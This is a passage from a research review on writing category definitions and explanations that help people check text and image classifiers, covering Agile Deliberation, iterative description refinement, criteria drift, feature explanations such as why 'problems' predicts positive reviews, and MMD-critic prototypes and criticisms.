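where t is the number of the current round, n is how often the user has already seen images from the group, and β sets the weight of the second term. A group is useful if, for instance, it exposed many of the classifier's errors. The second term is large for groups that the user has seldom seen, so the system keeps trying them.

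Agreement in step 5 is the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the images the classifier accepts that the user also accepts. R is the share of the images the user accepts that the classifier finds. R therefore falls when the classifier misses one of these images, unlike the recall of a person checking predictions.

Wang and colleagues chose not to use classifier confidence near 50% to find doubtful images. The classifier is a vision-language model (a language model that can also process images), and such models can be highly confident about images that people find ambiguous.

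Nine people without professional experience of content moderation each took part in two 90-minute sessions, one on "healthy food" and the other on "paid to play" (images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment). In one session they used Agile Deliberation. In the other, they searched for doubtful images and edited the definition themselves, and could consult a machine-written definition. They spent about 45 minutes on a definition and then labelled 200 new images. Their labels served as the reference labels.

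| Category and method | F1 with short description | F1 with finished definition | Change in precision (points) | Change in recall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.59 | +22 | −17 |
| Paid to play, by hand | 0.43 | 0.51 | +13 | −16 |
| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.58 | +11 | −15 |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 | 0.79 | +7 | −13 |

Agile Deliberation also beat the machine-written definitions, by about 0.07 on average. All nine participants preferred it to working by hand, and they found it significantly less effortful and less stressful. They rated the two methods almost the same for ease of creating a comprehensive definition, at 4.11 and 4.00.

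The last row makes the methods hard to compare. The people who worked by hand on healthy food agreed closely with the classifier before they had written anything, so they had little room to improve. They may have had more ordinary ideas about food. But everyone labelled the test images after working on a definition, and an hour of thinking about creamy salads may have made the Agile Deliberation group stricter. If so, the method created part of the gap that it later closed. Each average comes from only a handful of people, so the difference could also be due to chance.

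Wang and colleagues also tested the finished definitions on two other models, both versions of Qwen3-VL. For "paid to play", the definitions people had written by hand now produced larger gains than those from Agile Deliberation: 15 points versus 6 on the smaller model, and 12 versus 10 on the larger. Agile Deliberation kept its lead for healthy food. Some of its original advantage on "paid to play" may have come from Step 5, which selects the wording that works best with one particular classifier.

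The finished definitions raised precision and lowered recall for both categories, both methods and all three models. With only a short description, the classifiers had applied the categories too broadly, and the definitions narrowed them. Someone checking the images placed in a category would find fewer false positives, but would not see the images that the classifiers now wrongly leave out.

### Letting a language model rewrite the definition

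In Agile Deliberation, the user labels the doubtful cases and can edit every revision. Other systems leave more of the rewriting to the language model. In *Small Sample-Based Adaptive Text Classification Through Iterative and Contrastive Description Refinement*, Rajeev, Avadhanam and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a description of each category from about 20 examples. They then test the descriptions on another 40 to 50 examples. If the model gets more than 20% of a category's examples wrong, it receives the misclassified ones and rewrites the description to cover what it had missed. The process repeats for up to four rounds.

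Suppose a category of support requests covers login problems. If the model keeps misfiling complaints about virtual private networks, it adds them to the description. A further step takes pairs of categories that the model often confuses, such as login problems caused by software and those caused by hardware, and rewrites both descriptions to clarify the difference. Using the model's errors to find the category most easily confused with another is probably more reliable than asking an author to guess it.

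The method classified 91.1% of a collection of news articles correctly, compared with 83.6% for a language model without the refined descriptions. On a collection of encyclopedia entries, the figures were 84% and 76%. When Rajeev and colleagues added a category that they hadn't used in the refinement, the gains were 2 points on the news articles and 7 on the encyclopedia entries. They don't report how much of the gains came from rewriting the descriptions and how much from having detailed descriptions at all.

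The procedure treats every misclassified example as a fault in the description, but sometimes the label is wrong. If an indexer had carelessly filed the suicide interviews under mortality, a model would be right to reject them, but the procedure would still have it broaden the definition until they fit. After a few such rounds, the definition describes the labelling mistakes as well as the category, so users who check the wrong labels against it will find that they match.

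Definitions can also become too broad even when every label is correct. Rajeev and colleagues found that when the model was given many initial examples, it wrote descriptions that covered all their variety but no longer distinguished the categories. A person should therefore review each misclassified example before the model rewrites the definition, and decide whether to change the definition, correct the label, or leave both alone because the classifier made a mistake.

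### Do people label better with a definition?

All these gains are in classifier performance. Wang and colleagues also intended their definitions for human readers, but nobody else tried to label images with them. A wording that raises a model's F1 score might be long and tiresome for a person to follow.

A good definition probably helps people label more consistently. *Revolt* (2017), a paper on crowdsourced labelling, attributes some inconsistent labels to incomplete or ambiguous guidelines, and points out that screening out poor workers doesn't solve this problem. Careful workers will still disagree if they read a vague guideline differently. A direct test would compare labels from people given the full definition with labels from people given only the category's name. The medical-topic study did not make this comparison.

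*Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) comes closer. It compares ordinary labelling, in which people sort items into "yes" and "no", with a version that lets them make named groups within each answer. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) gives the example of someone sorting pictures of cats, who might create one group for cat posters and another for lions. She can later move a whole group from one answer to the other. People who could group items revised their labels more often, labelled more consistently, and preferred this method to ordinary labelling.

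Named groups under "yes" and "no" are roughly inclusion and exclusion criteria, so the result suggests that recording criteria helps. But people wrote these criteria themselves, and seeing similar items side by side may have helped them more than the names did, so someone else's definition might not work as well.

### When people change their minds about the criteria

Kulesza and colleagues designed the groups because of what they call concept evolution, in which people's idea of a category changes while they label. Amershi reports that nine machine-learning experts who labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart, gave the same label 81.7% of the time on average.

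For six of the nine experts, a statistical test of symmetry showed that the changes in their answers leaned in one direction, as one would expect if they had come to understand the category more broadly or more narrowly. Carelessness could explain some of the changes, but careless slips should turn a "yes" into a "no" about as often as the reverse.

The main objection to written criteria is that nobody can settle them before seeing the cases. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) make a strong version of this objection. They watched nine practitioners grade the output of a language model whose task was to pick out well-known people and things from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also discovered their criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

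Some practitioners added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two first required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model's output broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One of the two also mentioned twice that they had marked an output as bad to be consistent with earlier marks, although they didn't believe it was bad.

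Practitioners could interpret even a seemingly clear criterion differently. Everyone wanted to exclude hashtags, but one practitioner wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another was happy for it to list "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same automatic check for the symbol, which suited only the second. Applying the clarity test to "#Nike" would have revealed the difference, but as one practitioner said, "it's hard to know until you see it," and people tend to think of such cases only after meeting one.

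The practitioners had at most 40 minutes, so their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the criteria changed in response to what the model produced, and a new model would produce different outputs. They compare this to a court of law, where new cases keep raising questions that earlier ones left open.

The best reply seems to be that a definition can change over time and still be fixed at any one moment. The people who maintain it can number each version and record what changed, when and why. Each label then includes the number of the version the labeller used. Shankar and colleagues suggest a similar practice for automatic checks, borrowed from software development, in which one person proposes a change and a colleague reviews it before it takes effect.

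NLM has kept records of this kind for decades. NLM's *Mortality, Premature MeSH Descriptor Data 2026* (2026) notes that the heading dates from 2012 and refers users to Mortality for 1995 to 2011. Someone looking for a 2005 paper on premature deaths therefore knows to search under Mortality, and knows that this label was correct when the indexer assigned it. But the entry for the subheading "mortality" gives 13 July 2004 as its revision date without showing the earlier wording, so a user can't tell what changed.

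A record of changes also lets reviewers question them. Practitioners who relaxed "all proper nouns" to "most" may have corrected a rule that was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to suit the model. Outputs that meet the relaxed rule look fine to a reviewer who sees only that rule. A record shows that the rule changed after the model had failed it, so the reviewer can ask whether that was a good reason to change it.

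Changing the criteria leaves old labels out of date. Relabelling everything is often too much work, but usually only items near the changed criterion are affected, and named groups like those of Kulesza and colleagues would make them easier to find. Agile Deliberation's scoring has no step for finding and relabelling these items. It keeps counting labels from the earliest rounds, so if a user changes her mind, those labels will pull the definition back towards her old view unless she relabels the images.

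Keeping versions doesn't resolve the core of the objection, because the current version still won't cover kinds of cases that nobody has thought of. This is the main reason to include a rule for doubtful cases. If the rule is to send unfamiliar items to whoever maintains the category, that person can also consider each one when next revising the definition.

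## Explaining the words in the text and the words the classifier relies on

A good definition of the category doesn't help someone who can't follow the article. One participant in the medical-topic study worked out from the highlighting that "plasma" was a sign of hematology. Someone who doesn't know the word needs to be told that in most medical abstracts it means the liquid part of blood. Someone who does know it may still wonder why it counts as evidence for hematology, since researchers testing almost any drug may measure its level in patients' plasma. A dictionary can't explain that, because the reason depends on the classifier and the articles it learned from.

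A reader can know what a word means in a text without knowing whether the classifier relies on it, or the reverse. Some doctors treat wounds with "cold plasma", an electrically charged gas. A classifier that adds up word weights would still count "plasma" towards hematology in an article about this treatment, and only a reader who knows what the word means there is likely to object.

### Definitions inside the document

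Head, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Scientific Papers with Just-in-Time, Position-Sensitive Definitions of Terms and Symbols*, watched nine people read scientific texts they had chosen. All but one came across a term that confused them, and many were reluctant to look terms up because they expected it to take effort. The researchers then built ScholarPhi, a program for reading papers. When a reader clicks on a term or symbol, the program shows its definition in a small box.

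ScholarPhi takes its definitions from the paper being read, because authors often coin terms and symbols for a single paper. Authors may also use one symbol in several senses, such as k for a counter in a sum and later for a number of clusters, so ScholarPhi shows the last definition before the place where the reader clicked. This rule fails if the author goes back to an earlier sense without restating it.

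Twenty-seven people, most of them doctoral students, tested ScholarPhi on a machine-learning paper. Each answered one question with ScholarPhi, one with an ordinary PDF reader, and one with a reader that could fade out every sentence without a chosen term. They answered about 45 seconds faster with ScholarPhi than with the ordinary reader. They also felt more confident and thought the answers were easier to find, but they answered correctly no more often.

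Much of that last result comes from a question that asked for every meaning of the symbol T. The paper didn't define all of them, so ScholarPhi's list was incomplete. Participants assumed it was complete and almost always answered wrong. They did better with ScholarPhi on the other two questions. A checker who sees a single definition of "plasma" could make the same mistake, since nothing on the screen shows that the word has another meaning.

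The test also used unusually good definitions, which Head and colleagues had extracted by hand to test the interface separately from the software that finds definitions. When they ran that software on the same paper, only 24% of what it picked out was correct, and it found 6% of the definitions it should have. Both figures had been above 70% on a standard dataset.

Even correct definitions can distract readers. Head and colleagues cite research in which short explanations of unfamiliar words helped language learners understand a text, but they also cite studies in which adding hyperlinks made comprehension worse. *The Semantic Reader Project* (2023), an overview of tools for reading research papers, also treats distraction as a risk. An interface for checking predictions should probably mark only a few terms in each abstract.

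ScholarPhi can't explain "plasma" in most medical abstracts, because their authors expect readers to know the word and don't define it. The definition has to come from another source, such as a fixed list or a language model. NASA Acronyms, a browser extension, uses a fixed list of more than 25,000 definitions from the space field. *A Contextual Help Browser Extension to Assist Digital Illiterate Internet Users* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to define the acronyms on a web page from their context. An expert can check a fixed list in advance, but it gives the same definition in every article. A language model can correctly define "plasma" as a gas in the wound study, but it can also produce a fluent definition that is wrong.

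*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether models understand clinical terms in context. A model reads a patient's notes and chooses the definition of a term from five options. The four wrong options are the definitions most similar to the correct one, excluding near-duplicates. This makes the test hard for a model with only a vague idea of the term, but less suited to catching a model that confuses two senses of one word. For "plasma", the options probably wouldn't include a charged gas, because that definition is too different from "the liquid part of blood". The test also can't show whether a model would make up a definition, as it might when writing one for a reader, because the model only picks from a list.

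A system that uses a language model to define a term should give it the surrounding text but not the predicted category. If the model were given the classifier's hematology label for the wound study, it might define plasma as part of the blood. The checker would then see what looked like independent confirmation of the classifier's mistake.

### Why "problems" is a good sign

In Amazon product reviews, the familiar word "problems" is evidence that the customer was happy. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, attribute this to phrases such as "without any problems". Their classifiers ignored very common words, and the usual lists of these include "no", so the classifiers probably processed "no problems" as just "problems".

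The word "fit" sounds like praise, but in reviews of car products it predicts a negative review. Buyers mention fit mainly when a part didn't fit. Satisfied buyers seldom mention it because they expect a part to fit.

A word can also get a strange weight because the training data happened to contain a few odd reviews. In that case, the right response is to distrust the classifier. Qu and colleagues wanted only words that reflected a real pattern. For each of five kinds of product, they trained a logistic regression classifier on 200,000 reviews, half with one star and half with five. Each classifier reached an F1 score of at least 0.90 on 10,000 other reviews. For the main part of the study, they used only words whose removal made a classifier significantly worse.

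Reviewers can use the same word differently for different kinds of product. "Minutes" is a good sign for car products, because reviewers praise them for installing in minutes, but a bad sign for pet products, because reviewers complain that they broke within minutes. A general explanation of "minutes" would be wrong for one of the two, so the explanation has to come from reviews of the relevant kind of product.

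### Predicting which words will puzzle people

Most words a sentiment classifier relies on, such as "great" and "terrible", need no explanation. To find the words that do, Qu and colleagues used BART, a language model that can estimate how likely one piece of text is to follow from another. BART estimated the probability that each word conveys a positive sentiment in reviews of a given kind of product.

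A word is likely to puzzle people if this estimate conflicts with the weight the classifier gives it. Qu and colleagues looked for words with a positive weight but an estimate below 0.2, and words with a negative weight but an estimate above 0.8. They also included words with estimates in between, because these words don't clearly suggest either sentiment.

They checked the estimates against people's intuitions. Each of 300 online participants judged ten words as positive, negative or "not sure", which gave five judgements for each of 600 words. The score for a word was

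(number of "positive" answers + 0.5 × number of "not sure" answers) / 5

For example, three "positive" answers, one "not sure" and one "negative" give a score of 0.7. These scores had a correlation of 0.91 with BART's estimates, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Designers could therefore use a language model to decide which words need explaining without surveying users about each one.

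The correlation may be weaker for the words that matter most, because the 600 words ranged from obvious to puzzling and agreement about the obvious ones raises the figure. The method may also work less well for medical topics. Anyone can have an intuition about "problems", but a language model has far more information about hematology than a novice does, so it may fail to predict what would puzzle her.

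### Finding phrases that explain a word

Once they had the puzzling words, Qu and colleagues needed a way to find phrases that explain them. For "problems" and positive reviews, their algorithm works like this:

1. Take all the positive training reviews that contain "problems".
2. In each review, start with the word and widen the phrase by adding words to the left and right, up to five on each side. BART estimates the probability that each phrase is positive.
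3. Keep the shortest phrase with a probability above 0.8. If no phrase reaches that level, the review contributes nothing.
4. From the phrases kept, choose the most frequent. Then keep adding phrases that are frequent but differ in meaning from those already chosen.

Suppose a five-star review contains the sentence "I installed the filter without any problems last weekend." Some of the phrases might score as follows (the numbers are made up):

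| Phrase | Probability of being positive |
|---|---|
| problems | 0.05 |
| any problems | 0.12 |
| without any problems | 0.93 |

The algorithm keeps "without any problems" because it is the shortest phrase that scores above 0.8. The longer "filter without any problems" might also pass, but the extra word is unnecessary.

In step 4, the algorithm compares meanings by turning each phrase into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measuring how closely the embeddings point in the same direction. If it has already chosen "without any problems", "without problems" is almost a repeat, but "no more problems" also suggests that the customer had trouble with an earlier product. The phrases the algorithm found include "without any problems" and "no more problems", and, for negative reviews, "problems with" and "problems since".

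These phrases explain how "problems" got a positive weight, but not how the classifier uses the word. The classifier takes only single words as input, so it adds the same positive weight when a customer writes "problems since". The phrases also don't show how common each use is. This matters for "fit" because a phrase such as "didn't fit" can show what unhappy buyers write, but no phrase can show that happy buyers tend not to mention fit.

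### What the participants learned from the tools

The same 300 people then took part in the main experiment, in six groups of 50. One group had no tools. The others had one of the following:

- the label distribution, a pie chart of how many training reviews containing the word were positive and how many negative
- 25 positive and 25 negative example reviews
- up to five phrases for each sentiment, with three sample reviews for each phrase
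- the distribution and example reviews
- the distribution and phrases

Each participant saw four puzzling words. For each word, she judged which sentiment it predicted and listed situations in which a reviewer might use it that way. She also decided whether an AI system should treat the word as strong evidence.

People without tools got the sentiment right 50% of the time and the question about strong evidence right 25% of the time. An answer to the second question counted as correct only if the sentiment was right too, so someone tossing a coin for both would also expect to score 25%. The table shows where each tool produced a statistically significant improvement over having none:

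| Tools | Correct sentiment | Correct about strong evidence | Valid situations listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Example reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | No (narrowly) | Yes |
| Distribution and example reviews | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distribution and phrases | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People who had only the distribution gave better answers than people with no tools, but they didn't rate the system as significantly more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Both combinations of tools raised all three ratings. None of the tools made people significantly more confident in their answers.

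The example reviews probably failed to improve sentiment judgements because they included equal numbers of happy and unhappy reviews. Someone who reads 25 of each containing "fit" learns how people use the word, but can't tell which use is more common. The pie chart shows this, which would explain why the combinations worked well.

The pie chart also nearly reveals the answer. The correct sentiment was the one the classifier associated with the word, which will usually be the larger slice. Participants can pick the larger slice without understanding why customers write "problems" when they are pleased. One participant's whole explanation was "I see zipper is associated with negative reviews more."

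The question about strong evidence has a more serious weakness. The correct answer was always "yes", because the researchers had already removed the words that made little difference to the classifier. A tool that only made people more willing to agree would have raised the score just as much as one that improved their judgement. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may lead people to accept a feature superficially. A better test would include some words a classifier had picked up by accident, to see whether people reject them.

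The situations people listed are better evidence of understanding, but each one only had to match the sentiment the participant had chosen. Someone who wrongly thought "fit" was a good sign could write "fits perfectly" and get credit. Some answers did show insight into what reviewers leave out. One participant observed that "people don't tend to be happy if something just works."

### When the nearby words don't help

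The phrases a word appears in don't always explain why a classifier relies on it. In reviews of Chicago hotels, for example, the word "Chicago" is evidence that a review is fake. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) suggests that people who write fake reviews tend to give a hotel's full name, including the city.

To find such patterns, they gave four language models 30 words that reliably helped a classifier separate genuine reviews from fakes, and asked why those words might help. The models' answers yielded nine patterns, including that fake reviews often use generic terms and prominent place or brand names.

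A language model can make up a plausible reason for almost anything, so Qu and colleagues tested the patterns on 1,600 reviews. Each of the four models classified the reviews with and without the patterns in its instructions. The patterns raised every model's accuracy, by two to five percentage points. This is some evidence that the patterns are real, but the test used all nine together, so accuracy could have risen even if one of them was invented.

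The puzzling words were necessary for deriving useful patterns. One model, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, classified 67% of the reviews correctly without any patterns and 70% with patterns it had derived from the words. Its accuracy fell to 60% with patterns drawn from its general knowledge and to 63% with patterns derived from 60 sample reviews. Asking a language model what fake reviews are like, without showing it the classifier's words, can therefore produce explanations that make it less accurate.

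The patterns seem to help people too. Qu and colleagues report an earlier experiment with 220 participants, in which those who saw the patterns were significantly better at spotting fake reviews unaided than those who saw only the words. In a smaller study, all eight participants found highlighted words alone confusing and often made up incorrect reasons for the highlighting. When they also saw the patterns, most accepted some and rejected others.

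### From understanding a word to catching a mistake

The 300 participants in the product-review study judged words and never had to decide whether the classifier had labelled a review correctly. Their results therefore measure how well they understood a feature, not whether they would catch a wrong prediction.

Understanding a feature could help a checker notice when the classifier misapplies it. Suppose the classifier labels a review positive partly because of "problems", but the customer wrote "problems since the first week". A checker who knows that the positive weight comes from phrases like "without any problems" can see that it doesn't apply here. In a product review, she would probably notice the mistake anyway by reading the sentence. The explanation would be more useful for a difficult medical abstract, but participants in the study didn't have to read any.

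It might also make her too trusting. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that explanations showing which features mattered did not improve people's decisions and increased over-reliance. Someone who learns that a strange-looking word is good evidence may trust the classifier the next time it relies on one, even if that word is misleading.

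A classifier can also be unreliable even when the words it relies on make sense. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes a sentiment classifier that adds up scores from a dictionary of positive and negative words. Its reasoning is easy to follow, but it makes systematic errors with negation. If it scores "problems" as negative, for example, that score makes sense, but the word will count against a product that worked "without any problems".

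A checker would benefit from knowing how often the evidence leads to a wrong label. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that helps analysts investigate this in classifiers built from language models. These classifiers have no simple list of word weights, so the tool uses a second network to break the model's internal activity into separate features. Analysts can then work out what concept each feature represents and how it relates to the model's errors. For a simpler classifier, the interface could take the test reviews that contained "problems" and were labelled positive, and show beside the word what share of them were actually negative.

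## Showing clear cases and borderline cases

Some categories are easier to show than to describe. Most people can read a handwritten 2, but few could write a rule that covers every way of writing it. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, give the example of a 2 with a loop in it. An 8 has a similar loop but also a closed upper one, which the 2 lacks. A few pictures show this difference faster than a written description.

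Examples can also settle points that the person writing a definition did not think to mention. Readers may be unsure whether "a recognisable past era" includes the 1970s, and showing a film set in 1975 as an example beside the definition makes it clear that it does.

The examples that come to mind first are usually typical ones, which can mislead because many different categories can share the same typical members. If an interface illustrates Period Piece with three Victorian dramas, they fit "films with corsets and carriages", "films set before 1900" and "films set in any past era" equally well. A viewer who holds the narrowest of these ideas will feel confirmed and keep rejecting films set in the 1970s.

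*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) presents MMD-critic, a method for choosing less misleading examples. It first picks prototypes, which are typical items, and then criticisms, which are items that the prototypes represent badly.

### How MMD-critic chooses examples

The method needs a measure of how similar two items are, which mathematicians call a kernel. A common choice equals 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

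k(x, z) = e^(−γ(x − z)²)

The constant γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For example, six period films set in 1880, 1890, 1900, 1920, 1930 and 1970 can be placed on a line by date. If γ is 1 and distance is measured in decades, similarity is 0.37 for films set ten years apart, 0.02 for films set twenty years apart, and practically 0 for films set further apart.

Good prototypes should be spread along the line in roughly the way that all the films are. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far they fall short of this. Its square is

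MMD² = average similarity among all films − 2 × average similarity between films and prototypes + average similarity among prototypes

where each average includes an item's similarity to itself. The middle term favours prototypes that are close to many films, and the last term counts against prototypes that resemble each other. With two prototypes and one criticism, the procedure runs as follows:

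1. Pick the single film that gives the lowest MMD². This is the one set in 1890, with 0.651, because it has close neighbours on both sides.
2. Add the film that lowers MMD² most. The one set in 1920 brings it down to 0.230 − 2 × 0.260 + 0.500 = 0.210. The film set in 1900 is slightly closer to the other films on average, but it is so similar to the first prototype that adding it would only bring the figure down to 0.391.
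3. Compute the witness function for each film, which is its average similarity to all the films minus its average similarity to the prototypes. Of the films that are not prototypes, the one with the value furthest from zero becomes the criticism.

| Film set in | Average similarity to all six films | Average similarity to the prototypes | Witness function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 0.231 | 0.184 | 0.047 |
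| 1890 (prototype) | 0.289 | 0.500 | −0.211 |
| 1900 | 0.234 | 0.193 | 0.041 |
| 1920 (prototype) | 0.231 | 0.500 | −0.269 |
| 1930 | 0.228 | 0.184 | 0.044 |
| 1970 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.167 |

The criticism is the film set in 1970, an example that the viewer who expects corsets and carriages needs to see. A positive value means that the prototypes under-represent that part of the line, and a negative value means that they over-represent it. When the method picks several criticisms, it adds a term that favours dissimilar ones, so that they don't all illustrate the same gap.

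The witness function is older than MMD-critic. Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015), in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, used it to find where a statistical model most misrepresents its data. Kim and colleagues in effect treat the prototypes as the model. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) proves that the witness function ranks items in the same order as conditional resampling, which measures how much each item contributes to the overall discrepancy.

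### What a criticism doesn't show

All six films belong to the category, so they can't show what it excludes. A viewer who sees films set in 1890, 1920 and 1970 could still think a 1944 drama about wartime London belongs. To learn that it doesn't, she has to see it, or a similar film, marked as a non-member. Criticisms are unusual members, so they show only the inner side of the category's boundary.

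The line between prototypes and criticisms is also partly arbitrary. If the user asks for three prototypes, the film set in 1970 becomes the third. The label "unusual" therefore depends on the number of prototypes somebody chose as well as on a fact about period pieces.

The choice of similarity measure matters even more. The Alan Turing Institute, in *Prototype and Criticism Models*, warns that the measure may not capture all the meaningful relationships in the data. If the six films had been arranged by running time, the criticism might have been a three-hour Victorian drama, which would not help a reader see what the category covers. Similar criticisms turn up with real images. Those that Kim and colleagues found for two dog breeds included dogs in costumes and a black-and-white photograph. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), the criticisms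 for aeroplanes include many planes on a white background. These are useful to an engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on blue sky, but they don't clarify what counts as an aeroplane, because the background has no bearing on that.

### The test with four people

Kim and colleagues tested their examples in a pilot study. In each question, participants saw six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and had to say which group a new picture belonged to. The groups appeared in four versions: with all their images, with a random sample, with prototypes only, or with prototypes and criticisms.

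| What participants saw | Accuracy | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random sample | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

One participant said that the criticisms made it easier to find the defining features in the prototypes. Criticisms should have this effect, because a feature that also appears in an atypical member of the category is more likely to matter.

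The paper reports only four participants, however, and Kim and colleagues say there were three in their talk slides. Jitkrittum (2017), who presented the paper to a journal club, listed the number of subjects as an open question. The standard deviations were 20 percentage points with criticisms and 41 without, so the 12.5-point gap between the top two rows could easily be chance. The wider gap between chosen and random examples is more encouraging, but it comes from the same few people.

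The test also lacked an important comparison. In the reviews that the conference, NIPS (2016), published with the paper, one reviewer suggested that participants might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms. Another complained that the paper never compared the method with existing ways of finding outliers. The slides list that comparison as future work.

Choosing among six groups is easier in one respect than accepting or rejecting a single label. Participants could see the neighbouring groups on the screen, so they could tell where red foxes stopped and kit foxes began. Someone checking whether an article is about mortality has no neighbouring categories to compare.

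Later work has mostly improved how examples are selected. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy and colleagues, 2017) weights each prototype by its importance and treats those with the lowest weights as criticisms. *SAMOSA* (2025) selects typical and atypical items for people to label, and suggests that the atypical ones might help labellers work more accurately, but does not test this. *This looks like what?* (2025) surveys models that classify images by comparing parts of them with learned prototypes. It finds that the quality and number of prototypes are still the main concern, and that researchers have no standard way to evaluate these models.

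### Confident cases beside borderline ones

Qu and colleagues propose showing confident cases beside borderline ones, and cite MMD-critic as a related method. They choose cases by how close the classifier's probability is to 50%, whereas MMD-critic selects items that are unlike the chosen examples, regardless of the classifier's output.

That probability is a better guide to a topic's boundary when the classifier is accurate. The mortality classifier in the medical-topic study had an F1 score of about 0.30 on 200,000 unseen articles. F1 lies between precision and recall, so at least one of them was about 0.30 or lower. This means that most of the articles it labelled "mortality" were about something else, or it missed most of the articles about mortality, or both. The point where such a classifier's label changes is therefore a poor guide to where the topic ends.

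Two invented articles show how a classifier's scores can mislead users about the scope of mortality as a category. The abstract of the first says that 31 of 212 patients did not survive, and otherwise describes the hospital. It contains few of the words the classifier weights heavily and scores 51%, but anyone who knows the topic would immediately accept that it belongs. The second forecasts deaths over the next thirty years under different policies. It repeats "mortality" in nearly every sentence and scores 98%, although two indexers might well disagree about whether a forecast counts. A user who relied on these scores would mistake the clear case for the borderline one and the borderline case for the clear one.

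In Agile Deliberation, Wang and colleagues avoided using the classifier's uncertainty to find borderline images. Disagreement between people who know the category is a better sign that a case is borderline. If several indexers label the same articles, the ones they disagree on are borderline in the sense that matters to someone checking the category, and the indexers can record why they disagreed. Articles the classifier is uncertain about are still worth showing, but under a heading like "articles the system finds difficult".

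### Telling users what is missing

Qu and colleagues also propose listing the words that a borderline article lacks, which is easy for a classifier that adds up word weights. Suppose the weights for an abstract add up to 0.1, which gives a probability of 52%. If "rate" has a weight of 1.5 and the abstract doesn't contain it, the system can show that this word would have raised the probability to 83%.

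Choosing which absent words to list is difficult because almost every word that counts towards the mortality topic is absent from any given abstract. Qu and colleagues ask for missing evidence that is relevant to both the article and the topic, but they don't say how to find it. One way might be to list the influential words found in most articles that cover similar subjects and do belong to the topic.

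Such a list could help with the article about suicide survivors, because a reader who learns that "rate", "population" and "cohort" are missing may realise that the article never counts deaths. But the abstract with 31 deaths among 212 patients lacks the same words and is still about mortality. The message should therefore state what the classifier did not find and leave open whether the article expresses it in other words.

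Related methods exist for images. The 2021 survey describes explanations that include "pertinent negatives", features whose absence matters to the classification. For example, closing the gaps on the left side of a handwritten 3 would make it look like an 8, so those gaps are part of the reason to call it a 3. *Understanding the Extra Ordinary* (Dreyer, 2024) compares the concepts that a network uses for one image with those it typically uses for the class. The comparison can show that the network did not use an expected concept, which is closer to missing evidence than to a missing word. Both methods describe how the classifier represents the class, so they have the same weakness as the 50% threshold.

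### When the examples support a wrong answer

Ford and Keane tested whether people can use examples to check a classifier when they don't know the categories well. They recruited 96 English speakers from the USA, the UK and Ireland, and showed each 42 handwritten digits that a neural network had classified. Half were ordinary digits and half were in Kannada, a script used in southern India.

Participants saw each digit beside the network's answer and three examples, which were the training images the network treated as most similar to it. Before each half, they saw an average image of each digit, labeled with its name, and were told that people write the symbols in different ways. They rated how much they agreed that each answer was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ford and Keane counted a rating of 4 or 5 as accepting the answer and 1 or 2 as rejecting it.

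| | Ordinary digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that participants accepted | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that participants rejected | 77% | 43% |
| Average rating of wrong answers | 2.15 | 3.15 |

These percentages seem to leave out ratings of 3. Ninety-six people judging 12 right answers each makes 1,152 judgements, but the totals are 1,144 for ordinary digits and 1,097 for Kannada. If the same holds for the wrong answers, people who gave a wrong Kannada answer a rating other than 3 agreed with the network more than half the time. Participants spent about 15 seconds on each wrong answer in both scripts, even though Kannada was unfamiliar to them.

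Ford and Keane conclude that the examples helped people confirm right answers in Kannada but not detect wrong ones. Only the second conclusion is well supported. Every participant saw examples with every digit, so nobody knows how many right answers people would have accepted without the examples. They might have reached 90% just by comparing each digit with the average image.

Ford and Keane also describe an earlier experiment by Kenny and colleagues that did include a group without examples, but used only ordinary digits. The examples did not change how people judged right answers, but they made wrong answers seem less wrong, although people still recognised them as errors.

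The way the system chooses examples probably explains this. If the network mistakes a Kannada 7 for a 3, it is likely to find 3s that resemble this 7. The viewer sees an odd symbol next to three similar ones, all labelled 3, and has no reason to object. To notice the mistake, she would need to see some 7s as well. Ford and Keane suspect that examples help people understand variation within a category but not the difference between categories, and they suggest giving novices information about how much a category can vary. They also mention a proposal to show near misses, which are non-members that almost belong, but note that it was not based on a user study.

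### Inferring a category from five pictures

Even well-chosen examples leave the viewer to work out what they have in common. If five pictures show people sitting, standing and walking on railway tracks, she should conclude that the action doesn't matter. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) tested whether people draw this kind of conclusion.

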